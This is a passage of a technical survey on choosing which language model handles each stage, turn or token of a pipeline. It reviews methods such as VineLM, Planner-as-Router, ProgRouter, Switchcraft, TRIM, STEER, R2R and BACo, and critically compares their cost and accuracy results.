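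Other methods test complete tables but stop testing the poor ones early. SCOPE, by Huang and colleagues, keeps a range of plausible values for each table's cost and quality. It picks the table that might be cheapest while still meeting the quality target, tests it one question at a time, and drops it as soon as the results rule it out. On one task, SCOPE rejected 79% of the tables it tried within 40 questions.

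On new questions, SCOPE's tables cost 2% to 5% as much as using GPT-5.2 at every stage and scored higher on all three tasks. On the SQL task, for example, quality rose from 0.34 to 0.41. But GPT-5.2 at every stage was a weak baseline. On another task it scored 0.37, while a table found by random search scored 0.51 at 11% of the cost. Some of SCOPE's savings may therefore come from replacing GPT-5.2 rather than from mixing models.

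Hua and colleagues had most success with a bandit algorithm. After each batch of questions, it gives every table the score

average accuracy so far + √(a/n),

where n is the number of questions tried with that table and a controls how much the search explores. It tests the highest-scoring table next, so a table gets more trials if it has done well or if there is little evidence about it. This cut testing costs by 62–76% compared with testing everything. On the planner-and-solver task, the tables it chose averaged 73.5% accuracy, close to the best possible 74.3%. Changing one stage at a time, with several random starts, found the best table in only 52% of searches.

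Small tests cannot reliably rank similar assignments. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tried all 27 ways of assigning three models to three stages on 25 tasks. Rankings from repeated runs barely agreed, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.28, where 1 would mean identical rankings. One mixed assignment scored 26.7% for $20.52, while using Anthropic's model at every stage scored 22.7% for $39.58. With each task run three times, the accuracy gap is three runs out of 75, so the lower cost is the better reason to choose the mixed assignment.

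### Which stage needs the strongest model

In a pipeline that drafts, criticises and revises, using a smaller model often does the most harm at the revising stage. In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) varied the model size at one stage at a time and kept the largest model at the other two. Their Qwen3 models ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. The table shows the difference between the best and worst scores on two of their five tasks.

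| Stage changed | Planning meetings | Speeding up programs |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter | 16 points | 28 points |
| Critic | 9 points | 4 points |
| Reviser | 32 points | 50 points |

The critic's size mattered least on all five tasks, but even the smallest critic was better than revising without feedback. Weak revisers were harmful, and in 12 of 30 set-ups the revised answers scored worse overall than the original drafts. These results cover a single round of revision with fairly small models.

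A small critic is therefore a reasonable starting point, but critics also differ in which errors they catch. In a LiveCodeBench example from Chen and colleagues, GPT-4o caught an error that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had missed in its own draft.

For pipelines with a planner and an executor, studies disagree about which needs the stronger model. *PEAR* (2025) found that a weak planner did more damage than a weak executor, and that a stronger executor could not make up for it. Jiang and colleagues found that the answer depends on the task. They measured each stage's importance by testing a weak and a strong model in both positions. If a(S,W) is the accuracy with a strong planner and a weak executor, the planner's contribution is

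½[a(S,W) − a(W,W)] + ½[a(S,S) − a(W,S)].

This averages the gain from upgrading the planner when the executor is weak and when it is strong. The executor's contribution is calculated in the same way. With a small and a larger Qwen3.5 model, the results were:

| | Medical records | Financial documents |
|---|---|---|
| Small model in both stages | 60.0% | 28.7% |
| Larger planner only | 88.0% | 20.0% |
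| Larger executor only | 62.0% | 60.0% |
| Larger model in both | 92.0% | 57.3% |
| Planner's contribution | +29.0 | −5.7 |
| Executor's contribution | +3.0 | +34.3 |

Four tests were enough to show where an upgrade would help. The cost of an upgrade also depends on the stage. The executor typically cost about six times as much as the planner because it kept rereading its tool results.

### Planner-as-Router

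*Planner-as-Router* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) has a model write a new table for each request as it plans the work, rather than using one fixed table for all requests. The planner, Claude Haiku 4.5, divides the request into subtasks and lists which ones depend on others. It assigns each subtask to one of three price tiers (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7) and must justify its choices in writing. The method needs no training. A quick check sends simple requests straight to Haiku without a full plan.

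One request is to compare the number of software licences in a company's contracts with the number assigned to users. The planner gives the two database searches to Haiku and the comparison to Sonnet, because the comparison depends on both searches. If a subtask fails, the system retries it up to three times with the same model and then once with a model from the next tier up. If the last retry also fails, the system skips every subtask that depends on the failed one.

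Singh and colleagues tested the method on 54 business tasks, running each task three times. They excluded eight tasks from the main comparison because every method scored 0% on them, which left 138 runs per method. The costs below leave out the planning call.

| Where Opus ran | Correct | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Every stage | 29.0% | 1.82 cents |
| First stages only, Haiku elsewhere | 28.5% | 1.46 cents |
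| Last stages only, Haiku elsewhere | 25.4% | 1.27 cents |
| Where the planner chose it | 26.1% | 1.01 cents |
| No stage, Haiku throughout | 24.6% | 0.39 cents |

Planner-as-Router cost 44% less than using Opus everywhere, a saving well outside the margin of error. The accuracy differences are within the margin of error, which is about ±6 points for a study of 54 tasks. The whole range in the table is 4.4 points, or six correct runs out of 138, and the difference between Planner-as-Router and using Opus only at the last stages is one run. All the accuracies are below 30%, so every method failed on most of the tasks.

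The results therefore cannot show whether a strong model is more useful at the start or the end. In Planner-as-Router's plans, half of the tasks compared had only one subtask. If the other methods' plans were similar, the first stage of those tasks was also the last, and the settings in the top three rows of the table all used Opus for it. On one such group of tasks, writing SQL queries, the "first stages" setting still scored 58.3% while the other two scored 50%, but that gap is probably chance. Singh and colleagues also ran a small pilot on how errors build up from stage to stage.

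Planner-as-Router does not clearly beat the random-mix baseline either. Randomly mixing runs that use only Haiku with runs that use only Opus would give about 26.5% accuracy, compared with the planner's 26.1%. There is also little evidence that the written justification helps. Without it, accuracy on one group of tasks fell to zero and the cost more than quadrupled, but the full method had succeeded in only 3 of its 24 runs on those tasks.

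### When a fixed table is enough

A fixed table is a good choice when requests are similar and each stage has a distinct job, as in *GeoFaham* (2026), a system for analysing maps and satellite data after disasters. With GPT-4o in every role, it scored 0.808 out of 1. Upgrading only the planner to GPT-5.1 raised the score to 0.914, and upgrading three more roles raised it to 0.964. Upgrading the remaining two roles, which did simple retrieval, brought no measurable improvement (0.959).

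If the pool contains only a cheap model and a strong one, a three-stage pipeline has 2³ = 8 possible tables. A developer can test all eight without a diagnosing model or assumptions about how the stages interact. Two of the tables use one model throughout, and their results give the random-mix baseline. A mixed table is worth using if it clearly beats that baseline on new questions. The developer should repeat the test after changing a model or a prompt, since either change can affect which models work well together.

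If the best reviser depends on what is wrong with a particular draft, the controller has to choose one during the run rather than rely on a fixed table.

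## Choosing the next model after each stage

A controller that chooses again after each stage can respond to what has happened so far in the run. VineLM, the controller that Pagonas and colleagues built for the database pipeline, bases its choice on which models have already failed and how long they took. Other controllers also use what the tools returned or how far the work has progressed.

### VineLM's tree of model choices

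VineLM arranges the pipeline's 584 possible sequences of model choices in a tree. The root has eight branches, one for each model that can write the draft. Each branch splits into eight for the first repair, and each of those splits into eight for the second. A run can end after any of these stages.

Pagonas and colleagues compare VineLM with Murakkab, a system that picks a whole configuration before the run. Murakkab can use different models for drafting and repairing, but it must use the same model for every round of repair. This gives it 136 configurations: 8 without repairs, 64 with one repair and 64 with two.

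Each point in the tree has three estimates, which VineLM calculates in advance from questions with known answers:

- Accuracy is the share of questions that the sequence gets right by that point.
- Cost is the average amount spent, including on requests that finish early.
- Time is the total for a request that goes through every stage up to that point.

Requests that finish early lower the cost estimate but not the time estimate, because a cost budget only has to hold on average, while a time limit applies to each request. Suppose a draft takes 4 seconds and costs 2 cents, and half of all requests need a repair that takes another 6 seconds and costs another 2 cents. The cost estimate after one repair is the average, 3 cents. The time estimate is 10 seconds, even though the average is 7, because every request that needs the repair takes 10.

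The controller searches the tree for the cheapest point that reaches a target accuracy, or for the most accurate point within a limit on cost or time. In a small example from the paper, a cheap model followed by an expensive one reaches 91% accuracy at a cost of 11 units, while using the expensive model twice reaches 94% at a cost of 20. The controller starts with the cheap model if a request needs 90% accuracy, and uses the expensive model twice if the only constraint is a loose time limit.

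### Searching again from the point reached

When a stage finishes and the request needs more work, VineLM treats the point it has reached as the new root. It subtracts the time already used and searches only the branches below that point.

Pagonas and colleagues illustrate this with a maths question and a 15-second limit. The best plan on average was Gemma 27B followed by two calls to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first Sonnet call ran long, so the full plan would have taken 16.7 seconds. VineLM searched for a new plan, gave the last step to Gemma and finished in 14.1 seconds.

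Each new search takes about 1.3 milliseconds for the eight-model database pipeline and 6.9 milliseconds for a maths pipeline with up to six steps. Both are less than 1% of the time the fastest model call takes. The controller can also add the current waiting time at each server to its estimates to avoid busy models.

The accuracy and cost estimates stay the same throughout a run, and only the remaining time changes. If a request has a cost limit but no time limit, a new search will therefore choose the same remaining models as the old one. This matters for interpreting the two main results:

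- VineLM was up to 18% more accurate than the best Murakkab configuration at the same cost budget. This gain comes from allowing a different model for each repair. A fixed table with separate entries for the first and second repair could achieve the same.
- VineLM missed up to 85% fewer time limits than a plan fixed in advance. This gain does come from choosing again during the run.

Both figures are the best results across a range of budgets or limits. The accuracy gain was larger in a database pipeline with two models than in the pipeline with eight, because Murakkab could choose from only 14 configurations in the two-model pipeline, while VineLM could choose from 30 sequences.

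### Correcting the estimates for biased samples

Testing all 584 sequences on the 1,529 database questions would produce about 893,000 results, of which VineLM samples a small part. It gives a question to a randomly chosen drafter and, if the answer is wrong, continues with a randomly chosen repairer. It stops at the first correct answer or after the second repair. It saves the state after each stage so that several repairers can start from the same draft.

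This procedure tests repairers only on questions that the drafter got wrong, which are harder than average. Suppose the drafter answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. The other 40 go to eight possible repairers, so each repairer gets five. One of them repairs two of its five, a success rate of 40%. There are three ways to estimate how often this drafter and repairer succeed together:

| Method | Calculation | Estimate |
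|---|---|---|
| Average the repairer's own results | 2/5 | 40% |
| Add the drafter's successes, then average | (60 + 2)/(60 + 5) | 95% |
| Weight the repairer's rate by the share of questions that need repair | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 | 76% |

The 40% estimate is too low because it ignores the questions that the drafter had already answered. The 95% estimate is too high because it includes all of the drafter's successes but only five of its 40 failures. VineLM uses the third calculation. If μ₁ is the drafter's accuracy and s₂ is the repairer's success rate on the drafter's failures, the accuracy of the pair is

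μ₁₂ = μ₁ + (1 − μ₁)s₂.

The same formula extends to further stages. If a second repairer fixes 25% of the remaining failures, accuracy rises to 0.76 + 0.24 × 0.25 = 82%. The calculation relies on choosing the repairer at random. If the profiler sent the hardest failures to the strongest model, that model's success rate would again be misleading.

Pagonas and colleagues tested these methods at 2% of the cost of full testing. Averaging the observed results underestimated accuracy by a mean of 49.5 percentage points, and adding the earlier successes before averaging overestimated it by 20.5. VineLM's estimates were off by 1.0 point on average and by 4.3 at worst. At a slightly larger budget, the sequences with two repairs had only about 20 to 80 observations each, so VineLM also smooths their success rates by fitting a simple pattern across them.

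Sampling the eight-model database pipeline cost $48. Testing every sequence would have cost $964 with saved states and $2,764 without them.

### The acceptance test that VineLM needs

VineLM assumes that adding a stage never lowers accuracy. During profiling, when the right answers are available, it counts a sequence as successful if any answer along the way is correct. A deployed system doesn't have the right answers, so it has to rely on an acceptance test to decide when to stop.

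The estimates would hold in use only if this test rejected every wrong draft and accepted every right one. If it accepts a wrong draft, the run ends without a repair. If it rejects a right draft, the repair may spoil it. Keeping the earlier draft does not solve this, because the system still has to identify the right version.

The test in Ijaz's pipeline accepts any query that runs and returns a row, so it accepts some wrong drafts and rejects some right ones. Suppose such a test accepts half of the wrong drafts in the example above. Accuracy is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 68% instead of 76%. If the test also rejects a tenth of the right drafts, and repair spoils half of those, accuracy falls to 65%. Yang and colleagues found that revision can even leave answers worse overall than the drafts.

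Under this assumption, extra stages never appear to do harm, so a controller set to maximize accuracy will tend to use as much of its budget as it can.

Murakkab's configurations are all among the 584 sequences, so both systems benefit from the same way of counting. It is still unclear how much of VineLM's 18% advantage would remain with an imperfect test.

A developer can avoid the problem by profiling with the test that the finished system will use. An accepted draft ends the run, so its result, right or wrong, applies to every longer sequence that starts the same way. The formula becomes

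accuracy = P(test accepts a right draft) + P(test rejects the draft) × P(final answer is right, given the rejection).

In the example, the test accepts a correct draft on 54% of questions and rejects 26% of all drafts. The final answer is correct for about 42% of the rejected drafts, so overall accuracy is 0.54 + 0.26 × 0.42 ≈ 65%. With these estimates, a longer sequence can be less accurate than a shorter one, so the search has to allow for that.

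### Choosing by tool results

VineLM does not read the draft or the error message. If the same model wrote two queries and took equally long on each, VineLM chooses the same repairer for both, even if one has a misspelt column name and the other is based on a misunderstood question.

NVIDIA's *Stage-Router Routing* describes a controller for coding agents, which are models that repeatedly read files, edit them and run tests. Each model call in this loop is a turn. The controller uses the tool results from the last few turns to choose between a capable model and a cheaper, efficient one.

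Three signs of trouble count in favour of the capable model: serious errors, a lot of activity without reading or writing files, and reading or planning that produces nothing. Recent edits count in favour of the efficient model. The controller converts the total into a confidence score between 0 and 1. One full signal scores about 0.46, so at the recommended threshold of 0.5 the controller switches only with some further evidence. After a critical error, however, it switches to the capable model immediately. If the agent has recently edited a file and passed a test without errors, the efficient model takes the next turn.

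When the signals are weak, the controller uses the developer's default model. It can also ask a language model to judge the unclear cases, which takes another call. After a switch, it can give the new model a note, for example that the previous model was stalling. In ordinary chat there are no tool results, so every unclear request goes to the default model.

NVIDIA suggests setting the threshold by running the capable model on 40 to 75 tasks and the efficient model on about 20 of them. But its advice on reading the results appears to be reversed. It recommends escalation for tasks that the capable model failed and the efficient model passed, and advises against it for tasks that the capable model passed and the efficient model failed, which is where escalation should help. The documentation gives no accuracy or cost results for the controller, so a developer would need to compare it with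 a random mix of the two models.

### Choosing by predicted progress

Errors and edits only roughly indicate how close a task is to completion. *PROGROUTER* (Li, Abdelmoniem and Wang, 2026) instead calculates a progress score, g, from 0 to 1. The score starts from one of four states: invalid, recoverable, partly successful or complete. It rises with the share of requirements met, recent improvement and how much the last step changed the work.

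ProgRouter then predicts how much each model would add to the score if it took the next step. It picks the model with the highest value of

V(1 − g)y − Q(E − Ē) − aT − cE.

Here y is the predicted gain in progress, E and T are the energy and time the model would use, and Ē is the target for average energy per task. V sets the importance of quality. Q rises when earlier tasks have used too much energy, while a and c rise exponentially as the current task uses up its own time and energy. While in use, the system trains the predictor by occasionally picking a model at random and recording how the progress score changes.

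The factor (1 − g) makes the same gain worth less near the end of a task. A gain of 0.1 is worth 0.08V when g is 0.2, but only 0.01V when g is 0.9. This weighting could be wrong for coding tasks, where the last improvement may decide whether a program passes its tests.

Li and colleagues tested ProgRouter on coding tasks (HumanEval Plus and MBPP), maths problems (MATH-500) and questions whose answers need cited sources (ASQA). The table shows the score and the energy used, in joules. For ASQA, the score measures how well the citations support the answers.

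| Tasks | Energy budget | ProgRouter | Best other router within budget | Best single model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval Plus | 4,800 | 93.0%, 4,796 | 90.9%, 4,483 | 97.1%, 5,443 |
| MBPP | 4,500 | 79.4%, 3,376 | 78.5%, 3,857 | 93.9%, 4,804 |
| MATH-500 | 7,000 | 84.3%, 6,112 | 87.8%, 6,875 | 92.2%, 26,276 |
| ASQA | 19,000 | 92.1%, 18,373 | 89.8%, 16,368 | 92.3%, 21,887 |

On three of the four sets, ProgRouter scored higher than the other routers that met the budget. The differences on the coding tasks are small. On HumanEval Plus, ProgRouter led by about three tasks out of 164.

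The single-model results weaken the case for ProgRouter. On MBPP, Qwen 3.5 35B used 7% more energy than the budget allowed but solved 14.5 points more tasks than ProgRouter. Using Qwen for 93% of the tasks and leaving the rest unanswered would have met the average budget and solved about 87%. But ProgRouter used much less energy than the budget allowed, so it would look better if saving energy were the main aim.

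These results also show that a model that uses less energy per call can use more in total. On MBPP, a model with 0.5 billion parameters used more energy than the 35-billion-parameter model because it needed so many attempts, and it solved 8% of the tasks.

ProgRouter's progress score has to be adapted to each kind of work. A developer must decide what counts as a milestone and how to detect it, and a mistake in either choice would affect both the predictions and the predictor's training data.

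### Predicting which model will make the right tool call

A controller can choose a model using a trained classifier instead of a progress score. Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues (2026), in *Switchcraft*, trained a small classifier for agents that call software tools. Before each turn, it reads the latest request, the names of the available tools and as much of the earlier conversation as fits in 512 tokens. It then predicts the probability that each of eight models will make the correct tool call. The controller picks the cheapest model whose probability is above a threshold. If no model seems likely to succeed, the controller can return the request to the agent without choosing one.

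The training data record which models made the correct tool call in each situation. Agarwal and colleagues could not run thousands of different tools, so for most questions they compared the name and arguments of each call with a correct example. They based each model's price on what it had cost on similar requests, since some models with low token prices write long answers.

Switchcraft answered 78.3% of test requests correctly and cost 59% less than the best single model, GPT-5.3-chat, which scored 75.6%. With a larger budget, it reached 79.7% at 34% lower cost. It chooses a model in less than 17 milliseconds.

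Switchcraft abstained on 9% of requests, and some of the saving comes from counting these as free. Abstaining was sensible in most of these cases, because no model in the pool could make the right call. But an agent that then sends the request to an expensive model will lose part of the saving.

In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Agarwal and colleagues reported that Switchcraft was 82.9% accurate at a cost of $680 per million requests. GPT-5-nano scored 79.2% for $190, and GPT-5.3-chat scored 82.3% for $4,310. A random-mix baseline using these two models would score about 79.5% at $680. Switchcraft beat that by 3.4 points, a larger margin than any of the commercial routers that Wang and colleagues tested achieved. However, the test requests came from the same sources as the training data, and many were easy. The newer version adds a test on a separate source, where Switchcraft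 matched or beat every individual model at a fifth to a seventh of the cost of the strongest ones.

Switchcraft still often chose the wrong model when the choice mattered most. In the first version's tests, when only one of the eight models could make the right call, the classifier picked a wrong one 68% of the time. This resembles the routing plateau that Lu and colleagues found for single questions.

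An agent can get each call right and still fail to complete its task. The newer version therefore includes some tasks that agents carried out from start to finish in a simulated environment. Switchcraft did better than every individual model except GPT-5.4, which cost 3.8 times as much.

### Planning everything at once or acting step by step

Controllers that choose again after each stage depend on useful intermediate results. In October 2026, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested this on a related problem in *AGENTORCH*, giving models 650 business procedures that involved tools such as Slack and Salesforce. In one setting, the model wrote a complete workflow in advance, and software ran it without further model calls. In the other, the model chose one action at a time, seeing each result before choosing the next.

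Across 31 models, planning everything at once averaged 13.8%, while acting step by step averaged 46.4%, on a combined score for following the correct procedure and producing the right effects. Acting step by step required 15 to 35 times as many model calls in the cases measured.

AgentOrch tests workflow planning, not model choice, because each comparison used a single model for all the work. Many of the failures also had little to do with missing information. On average, 71% of attempts to plan everything at once produced no run that could be scored, often because the workflow contained invalid arguments or references. In a test of three models, showing the model these errors and letting it revise before the workflow ran achieved about three quarters of the improvement that came from showing it the results of a run.

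The gap was smaller for the strongest recent model, Claude Opus 5 with extended reasoning, which scored 59.9% when planning everything at once and 68.4% when working step by step. On a stricter measure, which requires both the effects and the final output to be correct, the gap was still 23 points. This supports the idea that a model benefits from seeing results before its next action, but it does not show that switching models at that point would help.

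### The cost of switching models

On each turn, an agent sends the model the whole conversation so far. The model's server can cache the results of processing the earlier text, and providers charge less for cached text. A different model normally cannot use that cache, so after a switch it has to process the whole conversation from the beginning.

In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) analysed 600 runs of coding agents and estimated that 98.6% of the text sent to the models could come from the cache. Ignoring caching would make the runs look about seven times as expensive as they were and exaggerate the saving from a cheaper model. Three of the five systems Kumar examined, including one with a reported saving of 72%, did not account for caching.

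If a cheaper model takes over for one turn, it saves money on input only if

its normal input price < the current model's price for cached text.

Suppose Claude Opus 5.5 is working in a conversation of 100,000 tokens, all but 1,000 of them cached, and needs to write 500 more. If cached text costs a tenth of the normal price, as Kumar assumes, the turn costs about 5.4 cents. Switching to Sonnet 5.5 raises the cost to 20.5 cents, even though its normal prices are half those of Opus, because none of the conversation is cached for Sonnet and all of it is charged at full price. Sonnet would have to write more than 15,000 tokens before its lower output price made up the difference. With Haiku 5.5 at its lowest price, the turn would cost about 1 cent.

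Another option is to send the cheaper model only the part it needs. For example, it can summarise a long tool result, and the main model then reads the summary on later turns instead of the original. If the summary is a fraction σ of the original length, this saves money when the number of remaining turns is greater than

(cheap model's input price + σ × its output price) / ((1 − σ) × main model's cached price).

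This formula leaves out the cost of the instructions for the summary. If the summary were one twentieth as long as the original, using Haiku to write it would pay for itself after one more turn of Opus, and using Sonnet would after seven. But most tool results in Kumar's data were short, typically between 118 and 286 tokens, so there was little to save. Handing them to a cheaper model increased the total cost in half of the settings tested.

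The number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost between runs (on a logarithmic scale), while the average length of tool results explained 4%. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a controller should consider how many more turns a model is likely to need as well as its price per turn.

Switching also takes time. *Dynamic Mixed-Precision Routing for Efficient Multi-step LLM Interaction* (2026) compared several ways of running two models during agent tasks. Processing the whole conversation after every switch added 31–54% to the time spent reading input. The increase was 7.5–18% when each model kept its own cache and read only what it had missed, and 2.1–3.8% when the two models were versions of the same model that stored their numbers with different precision. Switching between variants of one model can therefore take less time than switching between unrelated models.

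One model's cache may also be convertible into a form that another model can use. *Unified AI Gateway* (2026) cites experiments in which conversion was 2.7 to 25 times as fast as reprocessing the text, although it can introduce errors.

These costs do not rule out choosing a model at every turn. Pagonas and colleagues found that the cost of resending text was modest in their short pipelines, and VineLM's estimates already include it. Agarwal and colleagues found that, even after accounting for caching, choosing at every turn worked better than two simpler policies. Favouring the model already in use cost 7.3% more for similar accuracy, and choosing only at the first turn lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

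The cost of switching models depends on the length of the conversation and on which models still have parts of it cached. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) tracks this for every model in the pool, including models last used several turns earlier, and factors the expected switching cost into each choice. In a pipeline of separate stages, a developer can also reduce the cost by limiting what each stage receives. If a critic needs only the question and the draft, for example, using a different model for it adds little cost.

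## Switching models within a single answer

A controller can also change models partway through a stage. One model starts a draft, another takes over for a difficult step or even a single word, and then the first continues. Most of a long answer is routine, so a small model may need another model for only a few lines.

### Handing over difficult steps

Kapoor, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, tried this on maths problems that take several steps. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, writes one step at a time. A separate scoring model, known as a process reward model, then estimates how likely the step is to be right. The basic rule is

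if the score < k, the stronger model rewrites the step.

The stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, replaces only that step, and Qwen writes the next one. With a higher k, Claude writes more of the steps.

This rule ignores the rest of the solution, but correcting line 8 does little good if line 3 is already wrong. Kapoor and colleagues therefore tested two more complex rules. The first uses a small trained network that takes as input the current score, the lowest earlier score, and the length and position of the step. Its training reward is 1 for a correct final answer, minus a fixed penalty λ for each token Claude writes. The second is a planning method that treats the scores as unreliable evidence. It estimates whether the solution is correct so far, wrong only in the latest step, or unrecoverable because of an earlier mistake, and it calls Claude mainly when only the latest step looks wrong.

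The table shows how much Claude had to write to close 95% of the accuracy gap between the two models, as a share of what it writes when it answers every question alone.

| Method | MATH-500 | AIME (harder competition maths) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 25% | 43% |
| Trained network | 17% | 38% |
| Planning method | 18% | 28% |
| Best router that chooses once per question | 54% | 81% |

A random mix of whole questions would need 95% on both tests, so all three rules beat it comfortably on this measure of cost.

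The measure leaves out the scoring model, the small model and the text Claude has to read. Kapoor and colleagues suggest adding a fifth to TRIM's costs to cover the reading. That is probably too little, because Claude has to read everything Qwen writes. They estimate that reading a token costs 10–15% as much as writing one. At that rate, including all the reading would raise the 17% in the table to roughly 25–30%. Even this range assumes Claude's server keeps its cache of the earlier text up to date, which the public interface did not allow.

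The trained network solved 87% of the MATH-500 problems with 30% of Claude's usual output, while Claude alone solved about 82%. The scoring model may explain the difference, since it checked every step in the mixed solutions but none in Claude's solo ones. A fairer comparison would have it check Claude's solo steps too.

Claude had to write much less when control returned to the small model after each correction. On MATH-500, the threshold rule then needed 25% of Claude's usual output, compared with 39% when Claude finished the solution after its first correction. At the highest threshold in one analysis, TRIM solved 80 MATH-500 problems that Qwen had failed alone, and 72 of them needed only three corrections or fewer.

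The threshold rule depends heavily on good scores. When Kapoor and colleagues made the scores noisier by feeding text to the scoring model in the wrong format, the share that the threshold rule needed on another set of maths problems rose from 47% to 83%. A network trained on the noisy scores needed 45%.

### Using the small model's own confidence

A scoring model adds cost and may not suit other subjects or models. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes STEER, which avoids a scoring model by relying on the confidence of the models that write the answer.

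Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a raw score, or logit. STEER records the highest logit for each token and averages these over the step. For maths, it averages only over mathematical expressions. Across many questions, the averages tend to form a confident group and an unconfident one, so STEER fits a bell curve to each. The chance that a step with average Φ belongs to the confident group is

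P(confident | Φ) = π₁N₁(Φ) / [π₁N₁(Φ) + π₂N₂(Φ)],

where N₁ and N₂ are the two curves and π₁ and π₂ are the shares of steps in each group. If this chance is at or above a threshold, the small model writes the next step. Otherwise the large model does.

Suppose the two groups are equal in size, with averages centred on 24 for the confident group and 20 for the other, and a standard deviation of 2 in each. A step that averages 23 then has a 0.73 probability of being in the confident group. With a threshold of 0.7, the small model would continue.

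The table compares STEER with the large model alone and with the random-mix baseline, which is calculated from the two models' scores and compute use.

| Models and tasks | Large model alone | STEER | Random mix at the same cost | Computation saved by STEER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B), maths | 44.9% | 44.9% | 42.4% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-Math (1.5B and 7B), maths | 38.7% | 39.3% | 37.1% | 38% |
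| Gemma 3 (4B and 12B), other reasoning | 63.4% | 58.0% | 56.0% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B and 7B), other reasoning | 54.0% | 45.5% | 44.3% | 30% |

STEER beats a coin flip by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Some of that margin may come from tuning, because Lee and colleagues tried several thresholds and kept the best. The paper's headline result is 20% higher accuracy on AIME with 48% less computation, but the 20% is a relative gain, from 10 correct answers out of 120 (8.3%) to 12 (10%).

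Lee and colleagues also tested RSD, an earlier method that scores steps much as TRIM's threshold rule does. Its scoring model was trained on Qwen's maths solutions. With the Qwen maths models, RSD was more accurate than STEER (40.5% against 39.3%). With Gemma, RSD scored 43.8% but used almost as much computation as the large model alone. A scoring model may therefore be worth using only when it suits the model it is checking.

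STEER normally fits its curves to all the questions in a test at once, which a service handling one request at a time could not do. When it fitted them to groups of 50 MATH-500 questions instead, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 83.9%, slightly below the large model's 84.4%.

### Finding the tokens that matter

A controller can also choose a model for every token. This requires labels for training that show which tokens need the large model.

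Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, paired versions of DeepSeek's R1 with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. They labelled 7.6 million tokens as follows:

1. The large model writes a full answer.
2. At each position in that answer, the small model predicts the next token. If the two models agree, the label is "small".
3. If they differ, the large model continues from the small model's token to the end of the sentence.
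4. Another model compares this sentence with the original. If only the wording has changed, as with "let us" for "let's", the label is "small". If the meaning, logic or conclusion has changed, the label is "large".

The models differed on 10.8% of tokens, but only 4.9% changed the reasoning. This second share was 2.8% in maths, 4.7% in coding and 9.7% in question answering. A "large" label does not mean the small model was wrong, since its sentence might have led to the right answer by another route.

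At step 3, the large model could in principle continue to the end of the answer. If the comparison were also perfect, following the labels would guarantee an answer as good as the large model's own. Stopping at the end of the sentence takes much less computation but removes that guarantee. In a small check, following the sentence-level labels still solved 16 of 17 AIME questions that the large model had solved.

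These labels train a small network to classify each token as the small model proposes it, using the token and the small model's logits and internal state. The small model's uncertainty is useful here because it averaged 3.8 times as high on tokens that changed the reasoning as on the rest. With the large model writing 12.9% of tokens, the pair was 4.6 times as accurate as the small model alone and, on average, more accurate than a 14-billion-parameter R1 model. The pair also ran 2.8 times as fast as the large model, with similar accuracy. The 12.9% is well above the share of tokens labelled "large", so the network probably switches to the large model more often than necessary.

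*CITER* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead compared each model's predicted token with a reference answer. The label is "small" if the small model predicts the reference token and "large" if only the large model does. If neither does, the system takes the small model's token and finishes the answer with the current controller. The label is then "small" if the final answer is right and "large" if it is wrong. At least one model predicts the reference token 80–90% of the time, so most labels don't require finishing an answer.

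Finishing the answer when both models missed the token let CITER use up to 42% less computation than a variant that always chose the small model in those cases, at the same accuracy. CITER also used up to 27% less computation at equal accuracy than Co-LLM, an earlier token-level method that ignored how each choice affected the rest of the answer.

CITER's labels count a harmless synonym as a miss, while R2R's allow for synonyms but depend on another model's judgement. Both methods need direct access to the models, so developers have to run the models on their own servers. CITER keeps a separate cache for each model to reduce the overhead of switching.

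### What different training stages do well

The models in a pool can also be versions of one model from different stages of its training. A pretrained, or base, version has learned to continue text by training on a huge collection of documents. An instruction-tuned version has also learned from examples of requests and good replies. An aligned version has had further training on people's preferences or other rewards, such as one for correct answers.

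*Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested all three versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 18 tasks. The table shows scores for eight of these tasks, and higher is better.

| Task | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer when unsure (AbstainQA) | 62.9 | 49.4 | 44.4 |
| Writing varied film reviews | 13.8 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
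| Difficult reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | 38.1 | 26.7 | 35.2 |
| Avoiding common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 10.4 | 30.6 | 29.0 |
| Refusing requests it should refuse (CocoNot) | 11.9 | 64.0 | 53.1 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 27.2 | 37.2 | 56.8 |
| Following instructions (Alpaca) | 14.5 | 52.4 | 57.5 |
| Writing poems | 24.6 | 49.5 | 77.7 |

The aligned version was best on eight of the 18 tasks, and the other two were best on five each. The pretrained version wrote the worst poems by a wide margin, although Feng and colleagues cite earlier work in which base models were more creative. The pretrained version's advantages were in variety and in recognising uncertainty. These results come from one model family, so another may have different strengths.

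### BACo: variety from the base version

An aligned model tends to give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. For example, it may keep naming the same place when asked to suggest a summer trip in the United States. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Llama-3-8B. Ten replies from the base version contained about eight different meanings on average, while ten from the aligned version contained fewer than three. But the aligned version's replies scored much higher for quality (7.6 against 1.3).

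Their method, BACo, tries to get both by choosing a version for each token:

P(yₜ | cₜ) = w · P_base(yₜ | cₜ) + (1 − w) · P_aligned(yₜ | cₜ).

Here yₜ is the next token and cₜ is the prompt and the answer so far. The weight w is always 0 or 1, so only one version supplies each token. BACo switches only between words, to avoid broken words. It has four main rules for setting w:

- **Probability:** use the base version if its most likely token has a probability below γ.
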